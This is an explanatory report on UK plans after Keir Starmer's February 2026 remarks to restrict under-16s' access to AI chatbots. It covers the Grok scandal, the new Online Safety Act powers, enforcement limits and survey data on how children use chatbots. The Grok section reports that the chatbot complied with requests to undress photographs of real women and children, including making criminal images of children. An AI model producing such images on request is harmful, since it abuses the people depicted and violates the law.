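# Starmer's February 2026 remarks on banning under-16s from AI chatbots and stopping circumvention

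## What did Starmer say about children and AI chatbots in February 2026?

On Monday 16 February 2026 Keir Starmer, then the UK prime minister, visited St Mary's Church in Putney, south-west London, to talk to schoolchildren and parents about the government's plans for children's safety online. According to one report of the visit, Starmer asked whether under-16s should lose access to AI chatbots or have them only with much stricter controls on content, and how to stop children getting round the rules. AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are services that answer users' messages with AI-generated text, images or speech. The government didn't answer either question that day, but it promised to make chatbot companies deal with illegal content and to give ministers powers to act quickly once they had decided what else to do.

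The relevant law is the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its global revenue, and the courts can block its service in Britain, according to the Morning Star's *Social media ban for under-16s could come into effect quickly*. Since July 2025 the Act has also required sites that carry certain harmful material, especially pornography, to check their users' ages. DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) gives two examples of what sites can use for these checks, an image of the user's face and a credit card. Any method of establishing a user's age or age range is called age assurance.

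A VPN, or virtual private network, encrypts an internet connection and can make the user appear to be in another country. People use VPNs for privacy and for work, but a child in Leeds who appears to be in Norway may never be asked to pass the British age check. This is why VPNs came up whenever ministers talked about age limits.

The Act also had a gap. Parliament passed it in 2023, but its drafting began before ChatGPT's release, and its duties apply mainly to content that users share with one another. As Ofcom had pointed out, the Act therefore might not cover a chatbot that a person talks to alone.

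### The Grok affair

Ministers took up that gap because of a scandal over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that runs inside his social network X. Around the new year, X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in suggestive poses, and it complied. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child abuse imagery, found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that Grok had made, according to Island FM's *Get a grip on Grok, Starmer tells X*.

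Ofcom made what it called "urgent contact" with the company. Musk said on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated the same as someone who uploaded it. X repeated the warning the next day and promised to remove unlawful material and suspend the accounts responsible. The University of Oxford's *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse* (2026), an expert comment on the affair, raises the obvious question of why Grok made the images so easily if they are illegal. The government's February plan also focused on the product, whereas Musk had addressed the conduct of users.

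In early January Starmer told Greatest Hits Radio, "This is disgraceful. It's disgusting," and said Ofcom had the government's full support to act. X then limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, though some non-paying users reported that it still worked for them. On 12 January Starmer told a meeting of Labour MPs, "If X cannot control Grok, we will", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Starmer threatens to control Grok*, which also reported the subscriber limit. At Prime Minister's Questions that Wednesday he called the decision to turn the tool into a premium service "horrific", according to STV News' *UK Government will 'not back down' over row with AI chatbot Grok*. By then X was promising to comply fully with UK law.

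Reuters (2026) reported on 19 January that xAI had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. It had also blocked users from generating such images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without listing them. Downing Street later described this as the removal of the function, which is somewhat broader than what xAI had announced. Despite these changes, Ofcom continued to investigate whether X had met its safety obligations, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection watchdog, continued to investigate how X and xAI had handled personal data.

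By February, Starmer had been in a fight that the government could present as a victory. The law applied to Grok partly because Grok was part of a social network, which many other chatbots are not.

### The announcement of 15 February

Downing Street published its plans on a Sunday, in a press release written for use the next day. The UK Government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* contains both firm commitments and subjects for an upcoming consultation, and much of the press coverage did not distinguish between them.

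| Subject | Position on 16 February | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content from chatbots, for users of any age | Commitment | Amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill |
| Powers for ministers to act soon after the consultation | Commitment | Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, with a vote in the Commons before ministers use them |
| Keeping a child's online data after the child's death | Commitment | Amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill |
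| Limits on children's use of AI chatbots | Open question | Consultation |
| Limits on children's use of VPNs | Open question | Consultation |
| Minimum age for social media; curbs on endless scrolling | Open question | Consultation |

The measure in the first row made the headlines. The government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties", meaning the Act's requirements to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal material. The notes at the foot of the release, however, describe an amendment that would only *allow* the government to require this of chatbots outside the Act. The duty would apply to them once ministers used that power.

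The measure covered adults as well as children. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told Times Radio on the Monday that the aim was to stop illegal content from chatbots "for anyone, adults too". Several news reports described a broader measure than the government had announced. Digital Journal's *AI chatbots to face UK safety rules after outcry over Grok*, a story from the agency AFP, reported that providers would take responsibility for "illegal or harmful content", but the government's release promised action only on illegal content. The difference matters a great deal for children, because much of what worries parents about chatbots, such as a bot that encourages a 13-year-old to diet or poses as a girlfriend, may be legal.

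The commitment on children's own use of chatbots was limited to "examining restrictions" in the consultation. It did not specify an age or a type of restriction, and it did not distinguish homework assistants from companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or character. The consultation would also consider an age limit or other curbs on children's use of VPNs "where it undermines safety protections", which leaves room for children to use VPNs for other purposes.

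Ministers promised the consultation in January and opened it in March. Reuters' *UK eyes rapid ban on social media for under 16s* (2026) reported that it was already under way, which may be why some readers thought the February plans were further along than they were.

Starmer also addressed chatbots in a Substack post, *Giving children the space to grow*, putting them first on the list of next steps and promising to get their providers "firmly in scope" of the online safety laws. Starmer then gave three examples of how the new powers might be used: to set a minimum age for social media, restrict features such as endless scroll and autoplay, and limit children's access to VPNs. The examples did not include a limit on children's use of chatbots. Starmer said the VPN measure would make it harder "to get around age limits of services or certain functionalities". This wording could cover chatbots,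 although almost everything else in the post is about social media. Starmer ended by promising to take the time needed to get the decision right and then act without delay.

### The visit to Putney

On Monday morning, Kendall told the BBC's Today programme that the Online Safety Act had taken far too long, tracing the first discussion of it to a green paper, an early policy document, in 2017. She proposed something like the Finance Bill, the yearly law that puts the Budget into effect, so that Parliament would return to technology every year as it does to tax. Kleinman, Goldsmith and Keenan reported those remarks for the BBC in *We will do battle with AI chatbots as we did with Grok*. The same morning, she told BBC Breakfast that proposals would come "before the summer".

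Starmer arrived at the church with Kendall, the schools minister Georgia Gould, the Mayor of London Sadiq Khan and the local MP, Fleur Anderson, according to a local report, *Prime Minister Comes to Putney to Announce Online Safety Plans* (2026). National outlets called the venue a community centre or a community hub. Many of their printed stories, including Stacey's *Internet safety What the PM has announced* (2026) in the Guardian, are dated 17 February and use the word "yesterday", which has caused some confusion about the day.

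The two questions come from Maddock (2026), *As Keir Starmer weighs curbs on children's access to AI*, an article in the wealth magazine Spear's on how private schools should handle the technology. "We're looking at access for under 16s," Starmer said during the visit. "Should it be banned altogether? Should it be much stricter content control?" He also asked, "how do we make sure children don't operate [sic] to get around the rules?"

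Maddock took Starmer's "it" to mean chatbots and set the quotation directly after his remark about the "disgusting" results that some of them produce. The quoted words do not mention chatbots, and the article does not give the sentence that came before them. There is some reason to doubt Maddock's reading, because sixteen was the age at the centre of the social media debate, the government had attached no age to its chatbot plans, and the other accounts of the day mention a ban for under-16s only in relation to social media. The Independent's *Starmer pledges to act in 'months not years' to protect children* (2026), a longer account of what Starmer said at the centre, includes neither question. Starmer may have meant chatbots, social media, or children's access to the online world in general.

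The pronoun matters less for policy than it might seem. A day earlier, the government had promised to consult on restricting children's use of chatbots, and a ban and a restricted version are the two obvious forms of restriction. The UK Government's March consultation, *Growing up in the online world*, included both questions. But the quotation is weak evidence that Starmer himself had a chatbot ban for under-16s in mind, and no evidence that he favoured one.

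Other remarks that Monday were clearly about chatbots. In the version printed in Daily Sabah's *UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry* (2026), Starmer said "We won that battle in relation to Grok" and promised to do the same "with all AI bots". He also said that technology moved so fast that legislation struggled to keep up, so the government had to take "the necessary measures" on AI bots. Both remarks concern what chatbots produce for users of any age, not who should be allowed to use them. Several outlets attributed the sentence about forcing providers to obey the Act to Starmer, but it is the release's own text.

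Starmer said much more about social media than about chatbots, and was more careful. He called the status quo "not good enough" and said nobody could argue for keeping it. The government was taking powers to act "within months, not years". He seemed most concerned about design, meaning the automatic scrolling that keeps a user, in his phrase, glued to the machine. "We have to break that habit to stop the addictive nature," he said, according to Bernama's *British Premier Pledges 'Rapid' Action on Social Media, Under-16 Ban* (2026). He said he was "open-minded" about a ban for under-16s like the one Australia brought in the previous December, but made no commitment.

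A 17-year-old's question showed why he might hesitate. She or he asked whether giving young people the vote was "incompatible" with an age limit on social media, since most of them get their news there. Starmer agreed that young people hardly ever read newspapers or watch the six or ten o'clock bulletin with their family, and said the government must not cut off their "sensible, good access" to news. A chatbot ban raises a similar worry, because it would take away useful answers along with dangerous ones, but nobody in Putney is reported to have raised it.

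### First reactions

Children's charities welcomed the announcement with reservations, though their statements appeared in the government's own release and so were unlikely to be harshly critical. Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), wanted age limits that companies actually enforce, an end to addictive design, and action by platforms, devices and AI tools to stop harmful content at its source. He said these measures, if taken quickly, would give "far better protection than a blanket ban". He was referring to a social media ban, but his preference for safer products over exclusion applies easily to chatbots too. He also complained that the debate so far had overlooked children's own views.

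Andy Burrows, who runs the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, was one of the few to mention chatbots specifically. He expected families to see improvements within months, "including action against high-risk AI Chatbots". But he called the package a down payment and asked Starmer to commit to a new Online Safety Act that would make product safety a cost of doing business in the UK.

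The opposition parties, by contrast, criticised the government for doing too little, and focused on social media. Laura Trott, the Conservatives' education spokeswoman, wanted under-16s off the platforms. She called the announcement "more smoke and mirrors" and said the government would not say whether it wanted the same. Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister, called the consultation "delay dressed up as process" in a statement printed by Nation.Cymru's *No online platform gets 'free pass' when it comes to child safety* (2026). His rival plan was to ban social media for under-16s. The House of Commons Library's *Proposals to ban social media for children* (2026) records that the Lords debated the ban on 21 January. They passed it, in Nash's word, "overwhelmingly", and it was on its way back to the Commons.

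Munira Wilson of the Liberal Democrats made two complaints that are slightly in tension. She said the government was delaying and needed a firm timeline, but also that the fast powers it wanted would "limit oversight now and in the future". The second complaint is more serious, because a minister who can restrict a whole class of services by regulations, after a single vote, needs much less from Parliament than one who has to pass a new Act.

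Almost the only people who discussed whether children should use chatbots at all in these first exchanges were the education consultants Maddock interviewed. Thomas Harley, of the tutoring firm HRB Education, worried that chatbots give pupils the exact answer, so they don't have to work it out. Jess Harris, of Quintessentially Education, thought chatbots could help struggling learners and those with additional needs, provided they supplemented a child's thinking rather than replacing it. Both consultants sell tuition and so have an interest in the matter, but neither asked for a ban.

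The sharpest objection came from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, and concerned circumvention. The group claimed that the amendment to the schools bill was intended to restrict VPNs for under-16s, and called this "a draconian crackdown on the civil liberties of children and adults alike". It argued that a VPN company cannot turn children away without checking every customer, so adults would have to show an identity document or scan their faces to use a privacy tool. Biometric Update's *With shift in UK online safety policy, Starmer tells Silicon Valley* remarked that the group gave no source for its claim about the amendment, and that the plan was still theoretical. That criticism is partly fair, but Starmer had named limits on children's VPN access among the things the new powers could bring. Big Brother Watch had treated a possibility as a settled intention, but its point about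 checking every adult would apply to any VPN age limit that ministers later chose to enforce.

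## What legal powers could keep under-16s off chatbots?

In February 2026 ministers had no general power to set a minimum age for chatbots. They gained one on 29 April, when the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 became law. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* records that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law the same day. That Act gave ministers a different power, to make chatbot companies deal with illegal content. The government announced the two powers together, and each adds a section to the Online Safety Act, but only the one in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act could realistically support a ban on under-16s.

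### Which chatbots the law already covered

The Online Safety Act has no category for chatbots. It regulates services according to what people can do on them. A briefing for MPs, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), describes two main groups. User-to-user services, such as social networks, forums and dating apps, let people post material for others to see. Search services include Google and Bing. Pornography services, which have age checks, are a third group.

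According to Rei-Anderson's *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom considers a chatbot to be outside the Act only if it meets three conditions: its users can interact only with the bot, it cannot search across several websites, and it cannot generate pornography. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can all search the web, and Meta offers a chatbot inside Messenger, so the best-known products are at least partly covered. The UK Government said in its July response to the consultation that the Act already covered most of the chatbots children use most.

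The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), a paper explaining the new powers to Parliament, describes the remainder as services that answer only from the underlying model, not from the live internet, and don't let users share content. These distinctions have little to do with danger. A homework assistant that looks things up online is in scope, but a companion chatbot that never searches may not be, even though the companion probably worries most parents more.

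A provider's duties also depend on why the Act covers its chatbot. A user-to-user or search service must tackle illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, protect them from legal but harmful material, such as encouragement to self-harm. A service covered only because it can produce pornography must do little more than check users' ages.

Even when a chatbot falls under the Act, it is uncertain how far the duties apply to what it writes. In November 2024, after reports of suicides connected with chatbots, Ofcom published an open letter to online services. It said that when users create chatbots for other people to talk to, as on Character.AI, anything those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions this view because, for most purposes, the Act defines user-generated content as something another user may encounter on the service, and nobody else encounters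 a user's private conversation with a chatbot. The search rules have a similar weakness, since they cover results presented in response to the user's own search request, and a chatbot often runs searches on the user's behalf.

The government reads the Act more broadly than Rei-Anderson does. In July it said that chatbots in scope had to act on harmful content such as instructions for an eating disorder. If Rei-Anderson is right, the Act gives less protection than that statement implies, and adding more chatbots to its existing categories would not fix that.

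### Why Ofcom investigated X but not xAI

In January 2026 people could use Grok through its account on X or through a separate service run by xAI. Ofcom contacted X about the sexual images on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to its update of 3 February (Ofcom, 2026). Because X is a user-to-user service, Ofcom could examine whether the company had assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading there, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026).

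Ofcom had also considered investigating xAI but concluded that it could not, because xAI's own Grok service had no user-to-user or search element, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. So X had duties under the Act if someone used Grok on X to make and post an indecent image of a child, but xAI had no illegal content duty under the Act if someone made the same image in the standalone app, even though making it was a crime.

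Ofcom had one other basis for investigating xAI. AI-generated images fall within Ofcom's remit if they are pornographic, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*, and xAI's terms allowed users to generate pornography. Rei-Anderson reported in late February that Ofcom was still looking at whether xAI's age checks were good enough. Age checks only stop children from using the service, so they don't protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded.

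Ofcom's case against X has moved slowly, and the regulator was still publishing updates in October, nine months after the investigation began (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom states on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, that it is making no findings for now on X's duties to assess risks to children and protect them from harmful content, though it may return to them. It is still gathering evidence on the other duties.

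### The power over illegal content

Ministers proposed the chatbot clause on 2 March, during the Crime and Policing Bill's last stages in the Lords. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, told peers that work with Ofcom had shown that the Act's coverage was uneven. On 18 March, peers voted for a tougher measure that would make it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the regulatory system, as its own clause does.

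The clause became section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. This lets the secretary of state amend any provision of that act by regulations, but only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services to commit or assist "priority offences". These are serious crimes, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse, that companies must already take active steps against.

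An "AI service" here means any internet service that can generate content with AI, however little of its content is AI-generated. This covers standalone Grok, image generators and, presumably, the assistant on a furniture shop's website, so section 216A lets ministers exempt some kinds of service and set thresholds for others. They can impose the existing illegal content duties or similar ones, require companies to report child abuse material, and extend the rules on fraudulent advertising. They can also give Ofcom the power to demand information and issue fines. Ministers may apply a duty to all illegal AI-generated content, even where the Act's equivalent duty on social networks covers only the priority offences.

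The Act's existing duties may not suit chatbots. Rei-Anderson, writing a few days before ministers published the clause, pointed out that Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of bad material. Its risk assessments cover how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which makes little sense for a conversation with one person. Rei-Anderson also feared that a badly drafted extension could push companies into monitoring private chats, or make a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, test each model for possible illegality. The final wording partly addresses the design complaint because it lets ministers write "similar" duties instead of copying the old ones, and the UK government said in its memorandum that it wanted duties tailored to chatbots. The privacy risk depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

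Section 216A would be a poor basis for banning under-16s from chatbots, because much of what worries parents is legal. A lawyer might argue that a ban reduces children's exposure to illegal material, but this would stretch the power a long way, and ministers have another power better suited to a ban.

Regulations under section 216A must go through the "draft affirmative" procedure. Ministers lay a draft before Parliament, and it becomes law only if both the Commons and the Lords vote for it. Members can debate the draft but cannot amend it.

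The power has been in force since 29 April, but ministers had not used it by early December. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use it, which closes on 26 January 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that it would lay regulations before Parliament in 2027. It was asking which services to cover and what to require of them. The candidates included video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that ministers were proposing a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee, and were asking how to close the gap, not whether to.

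Parliament requires ministers to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already laid draft regulations. The regulations are now due in 2027, so ministers must submit the report.

### The power to restrict children's access

The power that could keep under-16s off chatbots came out of an argument about social media. The Lords had voted to ban under-16s from social media and to stop companies from providing VPNs to children. The Commons rejected both proposals on 9 March, and the government instead offered what the law firm DLA Piper (2026) called an "open-ended power". The two Houses still disagreed on 27 April, two days before the bill became law. According to DLA Piper's later note, *Online Safety Act* (2026), the final text was a compromise, with no immediate ban but a clearer commitment to act.

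Section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 adds a section 214A to the Online Safety Act. It allows the secretary of state to make regulations requiring providers of specified internet services to prevent or restrict children's use of them. Ministers can apply either measure to a whole service or to particular features, and can set a different age for each measure. The wording refers to children "of, or under" a specified age, so a ban on under-16s would specify 15.

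Section 214A applies to internet services in general, regardless of whether a service lets users share content, searches the web or produces pornography, so it does not have the gap that protected xAI from Ofcom. Ministers can also specify services by description, so they could write a rule for "AI chatbots" or "companion chatbots" without naming ChatGPT or Character.AI.

As worded, section 214A could support either an outright ban on chatbots for under-16s or the stricter controls that Starmer mentioned in Putney. The Act's examples of restrictions include a daily time limit, a limit on the hours of use, and blocks on contact with strangers or on sharing a child's location. Parliament evidently had social media and games in mind, but the examples are not exhaustive. Regulations could therefore disable a chatbot's romantic role-play for children without restricting its help with algebra.

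The minister must be acting to protect children from a risk of harm, and must take into account the different ways children use a service, the fact that it may affect children of different ages differently, and the responses to the spring consultation. These conditions don't forbid a complete ban, but a ban on every chatbot, from companions to reading tutors, would be harder to justify under them than a ban on the riskiest kinds. A company challenging a complete ban in court would probably make that argument first.

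Parliament votes on these regulations in the same way as on those under section 216A, so both Houses must approve a draft.

The schools Act also sets a timetable. Within three months of the Act becoming law, ministers had to report their progress to Parliament, with a plan for laying the first regulations in the following 12 months. The government published a progress statement on 15 June. If ministers miss the 12-month deadline, they must explain why and then have six more months to lay the regulations, but the Act sets no deadline for the explanation. The timetable applies only to the first regulations, so once ministers have laid a rule on social media, it does not require them to lay one on chatbots.

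Section 214A has also been in force since 29 April. In July the government said it intended to lay regulations on social media first, by the end of 2026, and others within a year. The lawyer Graham Smith still described the social media ban as "forthcoming" in November. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) quotes a minister as saying the ban will cover platforms whose purpose is online interaction, where users can post material and an algorithm operates. A chatbot that a child talks to alone does not fit that description, so ministers would have to deal with it separately.

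The Act also contains a milder power. According to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, section 72 lets ministers set the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their personal data, anywhere from 13 to 16. They can choose a different age for a particular type of service and make rules on checking it. Raising the age to 16 for chatbots would mean that a company relying on consent needed a parent's permission for younger users. That would fall well short of a ban, and it would not affect a company that had another legal basis for using the data.

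### Legislating by regulation

Section 216A is a "Henry VIII power", which means it lets a minister amend an Act of Parliament. Regulations under section 214A can also amend or repeal Acts, but only to make consequential changes.

While the schools bill was still in Parliament, the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, warned in *MPs give ministers powers to restrict entire Internet* that ministers could restrict any websites, apps and games they chose without having to show that these harmed children. The group argued that this undid Ofcom's work of assessing services by their risks, and that a future government could use the power against content it disliked. Rights for Children's *Last-Minute Powers* objected to the timing, because the government had added the clause while the bill was passing back and forth between the Houses, when Parliament does not examine amendments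 in the usual way.

The final wording addresses part of this. The draft that Rights for Children quoted didn't mention harm in its opening, whereas the Act lets ministers use the power only to protect children from a risk of harm. But ministers still don't have to prove the harm or wait for Ofcom to find it. Ofcom must provide research and advice if the minister asks, and must then publish the advice, but the minister doesn't have to ask. The worry about future governments also remains, because the power has no expiry date. The government said in July that it would use the power again if the new protections needed changing.

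Commercial lawyers noted the same thing without alarm. Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* advised companies to watch for "far-reaching requirements" that no longer needed an Act of Parliament.

Ministers replied that they needed to act quickly, as the UK Government had said in February. The March memorandum on section 216A added that ministers could not yet put detailed duties in the bill because they lacked evidence on which duties would work, and that waiting for it would also mean waiting for another suitable bill. They considered the power predictable because it was limited to illegal content and to duties similar to those already in the Act.

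Progress on chatbots has so far been slow, which weakens the argument about speed. More than seven months passed between section 216A coming into force and the consultation on using it, and the regulations will arrive at least ten months after Starmer's announcement. Ofcom may then need to write guidance or a code of practice. A new bill would probably have taken longer still, so the power has saved some time, but in exchange Parliament gave up its chance to amend the detail.

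The predictability argument is sound for section 216A, because a company can guess roughly what an illegal content duty will look like. It is much weaker for section 214A, because a company could not have learned from the schools Act whether its service would face a ban, a curfew or no restriction.

### Fines, court orders and Ofcom's record

Ofcom can fine OpenAI or Google up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. It can fine a smaller company up to £18 million even if that exceeds 10 per cent of the company's revenue, and a fine that large would be enough to close a companion app with five employees. These penalties would apply to an age limit for chatbots only if ministers included them in the regulations, which section 214A expressly allows.

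If a company ignores Ofcom, the regulator can ask a court for business disruption measures. These orders require other companies to stop serving the offender, for instance by cutting off its payments, or to block access to it from the UK. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains why the orders are awkward to use. Ofcom can start the process only while a service is still breaking the rules, so it cannot seek an order against a site that blocks British visitors when Ofcom contacts it, even though the site could readmit them the next month. An urgent interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one. The law also doesn't make clear whether an order can cover copies of the same site at new addresses without another court application.

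Griffiths suggested changing all of these and giving Ofcom a new power to order a provider to take interim action in an emergency without going to court. This power would need safeguards, as the letter acknowledges. It would matter for chatbots because a company can alter its product overnight and the evidence is in private conversations.

Ofcom's early cases were mostly simpler. Rei-Anderson, writing in February, described its targets so far as "low-hanging fruit": pornography sites with weak age checks, suicide forums, and operators that openly defied the law. Its action against "nudify" services, which use AI to remove the clothes from photographs, fits this pattern. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran one of these sites, £50,000 for failing to check ages, not for what its software did to the women in the pictures.

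That kind of enforcement can work. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. It announced at the same time that the site had introduced age checks. A companion chatbot that generates pornography has the same duty to check ages. Ofcom would find it much harder to act against a companion that is manipulative but not pornographic, because it would have to show that the service was in scope, that the bot's private messages counted as regulated content, and that they were harmful in one of the ways the Act recognises. A clear age limit under section 214A would be simpler to enforce, because Ofcom would only have to show that the company was letting in children under that age.

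Smith reports that the Act's supporters think Ofcom is too cautious and reads the law too narrowly, while the Act's critics complain of lost privacy and of companies removing too much content. Ofcom responds that it must consult, gather solid evidence, respect human rights law and hear from companies before it acts. These duties would also slow a chatbot ban.

### Small and overseas providers

Most chatbot companies are not British, but Ofcom says anyone who provides a service to people in the UK must obey UK law, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Ofcom also says this does not limit what people elsewhere can see. Regulations under section 216A can cover foreign services, but they must include a test of whether the service has links with the UK. According to the government's memorandum, a service has such links if people in the UK can use it and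 there are reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Section 214A does not contain its own test, but ministers can use the Act's existing provisions when they write the regulations.

Even when UK law covers a foreign company, fines can be hard to collect. Griffiths told the committee that recovering them was particularly difficult when overseas sites had no assets in the UK. Ofcom also cannot get a blocking order just because a company hasn't paid. If the site has since added age checks or blocked British users, it can in practice leave the fine unpaid without further sanction. Griffiths wanted Parliament to change this, partly to deter others.

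Some American companies, most famously the message board 4chan, deny that Ofcom has any authority over them. Rei-Anderson records that Ofcom had served 4chan with a provisional notice of contravention, and that 4chan rejected Ofcom's jurisdiction over internet services based in the US. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in an American federal court in August 2025. A small American company with an AI companion app could also reject Ofcom's jurisdiction with little risk if it had no office, staff or bank account in Britain.

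Smith also describes a perception in US politics that British and European online safety laws amount to "extraterritorial overreach". This makes a chatbot rule politically harder to enforce, since most of the leading chatbots come from American companies and a large fine on any of them could become a dispute between governments.

Compliance would probably be uneven. OpenAI, Google and Meta have British staff, customers and revenue, and would find it hard to ignore an age limit. An anonymous companion site hosted abroad could ignore it until Ofcom persuaded a court to block the site, and then reopen under a new name. A ban on all chatbots would therefore be less effective against some of the services parents have most reason to fear than against the large general assistants.

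## How do children use AI chatbots, and what harm is known?

More than half of British children have used AI, mostly for schoolwork and looking things up, while far fewer talk to it as a friend. The evidence that chatbots have harmed some children comes from lawsuits over a few deaths, tests of the products and what children say in surveys. Very little research could show how chatbots affect children in general, and none of the main studies finds that the danger falls at 16. Because section 214A requires a risk of harm, the quality of this evidence affects what ministers can lawfully do.

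### How many children use AI

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) draws on interviews with 3,426 children aged 8 to 17, held online and face to face between November 2025 and February 2026. Of these children, 56 per cent had used AI for at least one activity, rising to 66 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds. Ofcom asked about AI in general, so some of them may have used it only to make pictures. Ofcom had just redesigned the survey and warns that comparisons with earlier years are only indicative.

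*Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026), by the online safety organisation Internet Matters, gives a higher figure, with 68 per cent of children aged 9 to 16 reporting that they used at least one AI app or platform. ChatGPT was the most used at 53 per cent, followed by Meta AI at 29, Google's Gemini at 24 and Grok at 12. The survey covered 1,270 children between 15 September and 1 October 2025, a few months before the Grok scandal. It took place entirely online, and a parent answered questions before handing over to the child, so it may over-represent families at ease with technology.

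Both figures could also be too low, because children don't always notice that they are using AI. Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026) follows a small group of children from year to year, with 17 in the latest round. Most treated AI tools as interchangeable, and some used the ones built into Snapchat or Google without deliberately choosing to. Angus, 13, liked the AI summary at the top of Google's results because it saved him from searching several websites. A child like Angus might say he doesn't use chatbots and still read AI-written answers every day.

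### Schoolwork and everyday questions

The children in Ofcom's interviews used AI most often for schoolwork. A year earlier, only some of them had mentioned AI. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new "go to"*, published in July 2025, found that 42 per cent of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had used one for schoolwork.

Children use AI for schoolwork in very different ways. Taylor, 17, gave an AI tool her coursework and the marking criteria and asked for criticism before she handed it in. Amira, 15, sometimes had ChatGPT answer all her homework when she felt lazy and wanted to avoid a detention. Bryony, 18, submitted an essay written entirely by AI, and her college's software flagged it. Schools' guidance also varies. Arjun, 14, said his teachers told the class to use ChatGPT for definitions but not for essays, while several other children said their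 schools had banned it.

Outside school, children use chatbots to look things up faster than with a search engine and to entertain themselves. Billy, 10, asks ChatGPT for stories when he is bored, and Suzy and her friends had it write an episode of *Love Island* starring themselves and some boys from other classes. A ban on all chatbots for under-16s would mostly stop uses like these.

### Friendship and emotional support

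The full report on Ofcom's survey says that 11 per cent of the children who used AI had treated it as a friend or as company to talk to, wording that implies about 6 per cent of all children. Ofcom's summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), instead gives 11 per cent as the share of all children aged 8 to 17, nearly double that figure.

Many more teenagers turn to chatbots for help with their mental health. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales for *AI and Teenagers* (December 2025). A quarter had used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year. This is consistent with Ofcom's figure, because the fund surveyed only teenagers and asked about support rather than friendship. For example, a boy who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before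 an exam might count in the fund's survey but not in Ofcom's.

| Survey | Children and date | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 3,426 aged 8–17, UK, November 2025–February 2026 | At least one activity | 56% |
| Ofcom | AI users in the same survey | Someone to talk to, or "as a friend" | 11% |
| Internet Matters | 1,270 aged 9–16, UK, September–October 2025 | At least one AI app or platform | 68% |
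| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 aged 13–17, England and Wales, released December 2025 | Mental health support from a chatbot in the past year | 25% |

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16 per cent for casual conversation.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics, 2026) is one of the stronger studies of the subject. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, asking whether they had used chatbots for mental health advice, how often, whether it helped and whether they had told anyone. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2 per cent had used a chatbot for advice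 or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 per cent in a similar survey a year earlier. A similar proportion, 19.8 per cent, had received professional counselling. The study is good evidence that this use is common and growing quickly. But the sample includes adults, and the researchers questioned each person only once, so they can't tell whether anyone felt better or worse in the following months.

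Estimates for companion chatbots differ far more. For *Talking to machines* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and early March 2026. It found that 78 per cent had used an AI assistant but only 8 per cent an AI companion. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, reports that 72 per cent of the 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 it surveyed in April and May 2025 had used AI companions.

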